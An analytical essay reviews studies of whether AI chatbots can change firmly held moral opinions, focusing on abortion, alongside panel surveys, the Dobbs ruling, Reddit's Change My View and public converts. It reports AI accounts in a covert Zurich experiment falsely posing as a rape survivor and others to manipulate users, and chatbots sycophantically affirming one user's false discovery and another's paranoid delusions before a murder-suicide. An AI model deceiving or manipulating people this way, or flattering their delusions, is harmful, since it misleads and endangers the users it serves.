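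A belief that the government staged an attack can be as firm as a belief that abortion is wrong, and a person's friends may share it, but it is a belief about what happened. If someone relies on a claim about how steel melts, an AI that knows the engineering can answer that claim. Few of the main arguments about abortion depend on claims an AI could check this way.

In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers who had studied false beliefs say they were impressed that ChatGPT could shift even strongly held ones. But they find it "overly optimistic" to expect a single conversation to change the minds of people they know who cling to such beliefs. They also found little sign that it mattered whether people knew the arguments came from an AI. That is some evidence against Lyu and colleagues' suggestion that people may resist moral arguments less when they come from a machine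 because they don't suspect it of hidden motives.

### A debate in which the AI gave way

Some studies have not found that AI persuades people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. A third of them read a statement against their own opinion and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which took the opposing side. GPT-4o had information about half of the debaters.

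On a five-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 0.75 points among people who read the statement, 0.87 among those who debated the ordinary AI and 0.93 among those who debated the personalised one. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted.

The design Jiang's team used weakens that conclusion, because the control group also read an argument against its opinion. The experiment therefore measured only what a debate adds to a written statement. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 British experiments that a conversation added about 3 percentage points to the effect of a written message. Jiang's team had far too few participants to detect a gain that small, and its data are compatible with a gain of as much as 12 points.

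The team also measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, which can hide real persuasion. Suppose everyone in one group moves one step towards the AI's position, while in another group half move one step towards it and half move one step away. The average change is one step in both groups, even though only the first group moved towards the AI's position overall.

A clearer result is that the AI gave way much more than the humans did. It moved an average of 1.2 steps towards the person's opinion, and 1.5 steps when it had information about that person. Companies train chatbots to please their users, and a chatbot that starts agreeing halfway through a debate is a poor persuader. It might tell the man that he has raised excellent points about women's autonomy and leave him more certain of his opinion. The fast persuader would concede a point only if doing so helped its case.

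Even so, seven of the 166 people who debated the AI moved so far that they effectively swapped positions with it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found a much wider split in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They had GPT-5 argue against each person's opinion and asked for a new rating after every message. Their claims, such as "social media are making people stupid", came from an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents.

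Of 84 people whose ratings were tracked in this way, 44 changed their ratings by about 4 points out of 100 on average, and the other 40 by about 44 points. The overall average of roughly 23 points describes neither group well. The statistical method would have divided the participants into two groups even if their changes had varied smoothly, so the result doesn't establish that there are two kinds of people.

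Those who changed their opinions a lot mostly did so early, then moved partly back before the conversation ended. Jiang and colleagues also saw fewer changes of position as their debates went on. If this is typical, the first few messages matter most, and a persuader gains little by fitting more messages into the same conversation. But the conversations Moore's team analysed had only four turns, and a listener with a firm opinion might need much longer to start changing her mind.

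### Whether moral opinions move less than policy opinions

It is tempting to compare the results directly. These are the immediate changes in the experiments that give a figure, converted to a scale from 0 to 100 where necessary:

| What the AI argued about | Country or territory | Change right after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs, towards strictness | Hong Kong | 16 points |
| British policy issues (2026 experiments) | United Kingdom | 14 points |
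| Everyday wrongs, towards leniency | Hong Kong | 5 points |
| Immigration and teachers' politics | United States | 2.5 to 4 points |
| Trump and Harris | United States | 2 to 4 points |
| Transgender rights | United States | about 3 points |

The results in the table don't suggest that moral opinions are harder to change than other opinions. Ratings of everyday wrongs moved about as much as British policy opinions in one direction, while American opinions on immigration, a policy issue, moved about as little as those on transgender rights. The small effects all come from issues on which many people had already taken sides. How settled an opinion is, or how closely it is tied to a group, may therefore matter more than whether it concerns right and wrong. But the small effects also all come from the United States, so something about American participants could explain them instead.

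The British experiments from 2026 also used much newer models than the American ones. But in their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a GPT-4o model from August 2024, which moved British opinions by about 8 points. Crabtree's team used GPT-4o three months later and moved opinions on transgender rights by about 3. The age of the model probably doesn't explain that gap of about 5 points.

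Some of the gap may come from the AI's instructions. Crabtree's team based them on deep canvassing and moral reframing, and asked for short messages in simple language. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared instructions, those two approaches did worse than telling the model to use facts. An AI that supplied dozens of facts about transgender people's lives might have done better.

Teng's chatbot, however, worked mainly by asking questions and had a considerable effect in only five minutes. Its instructions said the change need not be drastic, and it always argued towards the middle of the scale, which left most people room to change their ratings. It also discussed one small event, which participants then rated. A person who learns that the manager was under pressure from her own boss has a reason to change that rating at once. Few details in the abortion debate would change a person's whole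 view in the same way.

To find out whether moral conviction itself makes people harder for AI to persuade, researchers would need to measure conviction beforehand, for example with Skitka's questions about core moral beliefs, and have the same AI argue with everyone. Neither Teng's team nor Lyu's reports separate results for people with strong convictions.

### The missing trial on abortion

None of the experiments above had an AI argue only about abortion with people who held firm views on it. Participants in Lyu's second study were asked about an abortion law, but after conversations about other topics. The closest evidence still comes from human canvassers in Los Angeles, whose ten-minute conversations had no measurable effect.

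A trial with AI would need only about 670 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 2 points. This assumes that opinions again have a standard deviation of 30 points, and that people's earlier answers and other traits predict 81% of the variation in their later opinions, as they did in Los Angeles. The unpredictable part would then have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

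The trial would need at least three groups. The AI would argue that abortion is wrong in the first group, argue that it is permissible in the second, and talk about something unrelated in the third. The researchers would assign everyone at random, whatever their first rating, so that regression to the mean would affect all three groups equally. Some participants would therefore hear arguments for a view they already held, which would help show whether an AI strengthens opinions more easily than it reverses them.

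An average change of 2 points would show success only by the weakest standard. Conversions among people with firm views are likely to be much rarer, and researchers would have to identify enough of these people before the conversations began to count them. If 1% of firm opponents changed sides unprompted and 3% did so after talking to the AI, a study would need roughly 770 firm opponents in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would need as many firm supporters in each group to test for changes in the other direction.

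## Moral opinion change outside experiments

The number of participants needed for a persuasion trial on abortion depends partly on how many firm opponents would change sides without a persuader. Surveys can estimate this, but only if the same people are asked the same question more than once.

Ordinary polls question new people each time, so they don't show how many individuals changed their minds. According to Gallup figures reported in Columbia Gorge News, 54% of Americans in 1975 thought abortion should be legal in certain circumstances and 22% wanted to ban it in all circumstances. In 2021 the figures were 48% and 19%. Perhaps hardly anyone changed their mind in those 46 years, or perhaps many people did and the changes cancelled out. *Deceptively Stable?* (2024) argues that opinions did change, but shifts in the make-up of the population offset those changes.

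### Telling a change of mind from a wobble

A panel survey follows individuals by interviewing the same people repeatedly, but their answers are noisy. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer differently after a bad week, and researchers cannot distinguish any of this from a change of mind with only two interviews.

A third interview can. Suppose a man says in 2006 that abortion should be legal after rape and in 2008 that it should not. If he really changed his mind, his 2008 answer is the best guide to what he will say in 2010. If one of the two answers was a slip, neither is a better guide than the other. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a formula:

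expected third answer = *a* + *b* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

Here *a* is a constant and *b* measures how predictable people's answers are. The most important number is *φ*, which is 0.5 if people always drift back to a settled view and rises towards 1 if their changes last.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the formula to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes had all been noise, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated their second answer in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in only about 18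 people.

That count is probably a little low, because the 129 already include some of the people who really changed. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer, and half of the others repeated theirs by chance, then about 37 people really changed. That is still only 1.6% of the sample over two years, counting changes in both directions and including people who never cared much about the question. The share is presumably smaller among people with firm opinions.

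This was also one of the less stable abortion questions. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, including many on abortion. They think most Americans have settled their views on abortion by age 18. Their method would miss a shift that moved everyone equally in one direction, but ordinary polls would have detected it.

Longer panels show more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six of them and points to growing evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Few people go through such a transition during a four-year panel.

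Abortion opinions also seem steadier than most political opinions. *Plus ça change…* (Converse and Markus, 1979) compared American panels from 1956–60 and 1972–76 and found in both that people kept their party much more consistently than their positions on major issues. *Stronger Issues, Weaker Predispositions* (Goren, 2024) accepts that most people's attitudes on most issues are weak but makes an exception for abortion and gay rights.

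People whose opinion on abortion conflicts with their party's sometimes change their party ties rather than their opinion. In *Moral Power*, Goren and Chapp (2017) used four panels from 1992 to 2012 and found that people revised their party ties and even their religious leanings to fit their views on such issues. Killian and Wilcox found that Democrats who opposed abortion were more likely than other Democrats to become Republicans. This complicates the idea that people hold on to an opinion mainly to stay in good standing with their group.

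### After the Dobbs ruling

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion that *Roe v. Wade* had established in 1973. Almost all Americans must have heard the arguments that followed. If public debate could change firm opinions on abortion, it should have done so then.

Researchers happened to survey about 2,100 people on abortion in April 2022, just before a draft of the US Supreme Court's ruling restricting abortion rights leaked. They surveyed the same people again after the leak and once more after the ruling. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (2024) reports that the ruling had no direct influence on personal opinions. About 60% supported legal abortion both before and after, according to Gilson's *How the Supreme Court's Abortion Ruling Played* (2023).

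Some related beliefs did change. The case concerned a ban on abortion after 15 weeks, and people of both parties came to think that a fetus can survive outside the womb earlier than they had thought. They also came to believe that more of the public supported abortion rights, but their own opinions on abortion did not change. This is discouraging for a persuader that plans to change the woman's mind with medical facts or opinion polls, though the ruling did not present either as an argument aimed at her.

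Surveys from later in the year found somewhat more movement. In *Assessing the impact of the Dobbs v. Jackson decision on abortion attitudes*, Bueno, Mena-Meléndez and colleagues (2025) questioned 734 people just before the ruling and again in October and November. Each time they asked whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. The second time, 19% gave a more permissive answer and 13% gave a stricter one.

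| How people described themselves | More permissive answer | Stricter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice | 16% | 12% |
| Both, neither or no answer | 28% | 16% |
| Pro-life | 19% | 12% |

With only two interviews, much of this change could be noise. If random changes were equally common in both directions, they could explain all 89 stricter answers and 89 of the 134 more permissive ones. That leaves a net shift of about 45 people, or 6%. The COVID States Project found a similar rise of 1 to 5 percentage points in support for abortion across nine scenarios.

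The figures for people who called themselves pro-life are especially hard to interpret, because anyone who had already chosen the strictest answer could only move in the permissive direction. Random variation in answers would therefore produce some apparent softening even if no one's opinion had changed.

Some of the changes were probably real. A 26-year-old woman who described herself as pro-life told the researchers that she had not expected to feel strongly about the ruling, but then realised she thought it wrong to take away access to safe, legal abortion. Nobody seems to have argued her into this view. A law she had perhaps thought of in the abstract had come into force, and she disliked the result. Her change of opinion also concerned the law, and she still called herself pro-life.

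People were not very good at reporting their own changes. Among those who identified as pro-choice, 34% said the ruling had made them more supportive of abortion, but only 16% gave a more permissive answer than before, though some of the others had already chosen the most permissive answer. Among those who identified as pro-life, 16% said they had become more opposed, but more members of the group had moved towards favouring legal abortion than away from it.

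Abortion opinions look steady over longer periods too. Good Authority's *The deep complexity of public opinion about abortion* (2026) describes work by Natalie Hernandez and her colleagues, who found considerable stability over four years. Hernandez also asked people the latest week at which they would allow an abortion for each of several reasons. Many who had said "always legal" set limits, and many who had said "never legal" allowed exceptions, especially when the woman's life was in danger. A persuader might be able to shift those limits without getting anyone to switch sides.

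### Why same-sex marriage was different

Opinion on same-sex marriage changed quickly over the same years, partly because older people died and younger, more accepting people replaced them. Many individuals also changed their minds. All six questions on gay rights in Kiley and Vaisey's data showed lasting change. Support for legalising marijuana also rose, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mostly to generational replacement.

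Baldassarri and Park's *Was There a Culture War?* finds that Democrats and Republicans both adopted more progressive views on moral issues, Democrats first. So moral opinions can change on a large scale, even among people whose party was slow to approve of the change.

Research summarised by the Annenberg School for Communication followed a panel of Americans from 2008 to 2016 and tested three explanations for the change in opinion on same-sex marriage: more contact with gay men and lesbians, declining religiosity and rising education levels. All three seem to have contributed. Kiley and Vaisey instead stress that political leaders, including President Obama and some Republicans, publicly changed their position.

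A persuader limited to conversation can supply very little of this personal contact. It can tell someone about a gay couple or a senator who changed his mind, but it cannot be a gay relative whom that person already knows. Deep canvassers in Miami reproduced some of the effect of contact with a ten-minute conversation, but the same approach failed on abortion in Los Angeles.

Contact may also change fewer minds about abortion than about gay marriage. People who come out tell their families, but many women never mention an abortion, so someone can know several who have had one without realising it. Opponents of abortion also believe that every abortion has a victim, whereas a wedding between two men has no obvious victim, which makes it easy for a guest to conclude that he was wrong to object.

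### People who changed sides in public

A few well-known campaigners have switched sides in the abortion debate, and their own accounts give some idea of why.

Bernard Nathanson, a New York obstetrician, helped found the abortion rights group NARAL in 1969 and directed a clinic that by his count performed 60,000 abortions. After leaving the clinic, he worked in a hospital where new technology, above all ultrasound, let him watch the fetus. He published his doubts in a medical journal in 1974 and argued against most abortions in his 1979 book *Aborting America*. He was an atheist at the time and became a Catholic only in 1996, so his conversion can hardly have caused the change.

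Nathanson presented his new view as a conclusion from evidence, but as an obstetrician he had known fetal anatomy for decades. Ultrasound mainly added the experience of seeing a fetus move, which seems to have affected him in a way that the facts had not.

Rob Schenck, an evangelical minister, moved in the opposite direction. He took part in blockades of abortion clinics in the 1980s and 1990s and later lobbied in Washington, but in a 2019 essay in *The New York Times* he announced that he now supported *Roe v. Wade*. He said the change had taken about a decade, and put much of it down to what he had learned about poor women facing unwanted pregnancies. In his 2018 memoir, *Costly Grace*, he also credits his study of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who resisted the Nazis, with making him question his political allies. The 2019 essay was about what the law should be, so he too may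 have changed his view of bans more than his view of abortion.

Relationships mattered most in the case of Norma McCorvey, the "Jane Roe" of *Roe v. Wade*. In 1995 she was working at a clinic in Dallas when the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue moved in next door. She befriended its staff, its leader baptised her, and she campaigned against abortion for years. In the documentary *AKA Jane Roe*, released in 2020 after her death, she says she took the movement's money and said what it wanted her to say. Some who knew her insist her conversion was sincere. It may now be impossible to find out, but anyone relying only on her public statements at the time would have considered her a complete and lasting convert.

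All three accounts come from people looking back, and the survey after Dobbs suggests that people misjudge how their own opinions changed even over the previous few months. Converts who go public also have an audience to persuade, and a story about discovering the truth is more persuasive than one about making new friends. There is also no record of the doctors who watched the same ultrasound images and continued to perform abortions.

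Still, the accounts agree on a few points that don't obviously flatter their narrators. Nathanson and Schenck took years to change. Both dealt with abortion constantly in their work, which few of its opponents or supporters do. Neither attributes the change to a single conversation with an opponent, although both must have had hundreds.

### Asking to be argued with

People sometimes change their minds when arguing with strangers, and the Reddit forum Change My View keeps a record of this. A user posts an opinion with reasons and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's view, even partly, the user awards its writer a badge called a delta.

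Tan and colleagues (2016) collected thousands of these discussions for *Winning Arguments*. They found that a challenger's success was associated with how early they joined, how much back and forth followed, and how their wording related to the original poster's. They noted that many posters were not persuaded, even in this favourable setting.

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, used 3,051 of these posts to test whether a language model could predict a change of mind. They cut each discussion off at a random point and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 how likely the poster was to award a delta. They scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a delta as 1 and no delta as 0.

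Even after the team adjusted the models' forecasts using some real outcomes, they scored 2% to 3% worse than a simple reference forecast. This matters because the fast persuader is supposed to use its spare time to predict how the woman will react to each possible reply. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and stronger models may well predict better, but the result suggests that half a conversation reveals little about whether someone will give way.

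The forecasts improved when the team added information about the replies' style. Conceding a point and showing empathy were associated with more deltas, while attacking the poster's assumptions and changing the subject were associated with fewer. Logical reasoning and evidence had a weak negative association with success. This finding appears to contradict the British experiments, in which the persuaders who made the most factual claims did best.

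The forum results may differ from the experimental ones because people on the forum choose how to respond to each poster. They are more likely to concede a point to a poster who already sounds reasonable, and they may send more evidence and more attacks to stubborn posters. A language model also did most of the labelling, and it could mark only whether a reply used evidence, not whether it used evidence well. The experiments are the better guide to what causes a change of opinion because they assigned listeners to persuaders at random, but they did not vary the number of claims at random.

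Change My View is also an unusually easy place to persuade people. Users choose which opinions to expose, and presumably pick ones they already doubt. They have set aside time to read replies, and they win approval there for changing their minds. Freeborn and colleagues add that polarising political topics are under-represented. Someone who has opposed abortion for twenty years is unlikely to post there, and deciding to do so would suggest that their opinion had become less firm.

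### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on the same forum without telling anyone. Over several months from late 2024, accounts run by language models posted more than 1,000 comments. Some comments were tailored to the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, which a second model had guessed from the person's earlier posts.

According to a draft summary, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human users' comments did. If that is right, the result is striking, because the posters believed they were talking to people and had no experimenter to please.

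The comparison is weaker than it sounds because posters did not see AI and human comments under matched conditions, and the human average includes anyone who typed a quick reply. An AI could beat that average and still be far less persuasive than a skilled debater. A delta also records only what the poster said at the time, and it can be given for a small change in view.

The AI also lied about who it was, claiming to be, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Kalla's work on canvassing suggests that a good personal story matters a great deal, so these false identities may account for some of the effect. The result is therefore mainly evidence about a fast persuader that is allowed to lie.

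The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had profiled users and manipulated them on painful subjects. Reddit condemned the study and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that a test in which people knew about the AI would have been unrealistic. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Other researchers cannot check the claim without a full paper or the data, so it should carry much less weight than the published experiments.

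### Weeks and months with a chatbot

Some people have talked to a chatbot for far longer than any experiment has lasted, and a few have come away with extraordinary new beliefs. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He became convinced that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. When he repeatedly asked whether this was real, ChatGPT assured him that it was.

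*The Wall Street Journal* reported a much worse case that month. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, talked to ChatGPT for months while he became convinced that people, including his mother, were plotting against him. The chatbot often agreed with him. He killed his mother and then himself.

In these cases, people had long conversations with a chatbot and held strong beliefs, but it is unclear which came first. Soelberg had a history of mental illness before he began using one. Someone with growing suspicions may turn to a chatbot because friends have stopped listening, so the belief could lead to the conversations. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would have developed delusions anyway. Journalists also have little reason to write about people who talk to a chatbot for 300 hours without changing their opinions.

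To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign people to months of conversation or none. Trying to induce delusions this way would be indefensible. Researchers could run the experiment on ordinary opinions, though it would be expensive.

Even if the chatbot did cause the beliefs, it did so by agreeing with Brooks, who hoped he had found something important, and with Soelberg, who already feared a plot. The fast persuader, though, has to oppose what the woman believes. The cases are more relevant to trust, because Brooks kept believing ChatGPT through weeks of doubt, roughly the position Barnes imagines a successful persuader reaching. A persuader might earn that trust on other subjects before raising abortion.

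### Leaving, asking friends and hearing the other side

None of this works unless the woman keeps coming back. If one person in ten drops out after each conversation, 39% will remain for the tenth (0.9^9). A persuader that converted half of those remaining would have converted about 19% of the people it started with. People with the firmest opinions probably leave soonest, as may have happened in the experiment by Crabtree's team.

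Between conversations with the persuader, she goes back to people who share her old view. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in social behaviour last better than changes in private attitudes. They suggest that someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who help keep the habit going. But people at her pregnancy charity would discourage a new opinion on abortion. Even ten minutes a week on the subject adds up to more than four hours in six months.

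Nathanson, Schenck and McCorvey all found new allies when they changed sides. The fast persuader could point the woman towards a group that would welcome her, but if she joined it, its members would do part of the persuading.

Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, and got the response that the discovery was almost certainly not real. The woman could likewise paste the persuader's best argument into another AI system and ask for the strongest reply. If that system were equally capable, the persuader would lose much of its advantage in finding arguments, though it would still have more information about her.

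This protection works only if she uses it. A persuader that expects her to ask around can raise the obvious objections first and answer them, which psychologists call inoculation. It can also choose points on which her priest and her friends have little to say. But it cannot stop her from asking them, and someone who has just begun to doubt a belief she has held for twenty years has a strong reason to ask.
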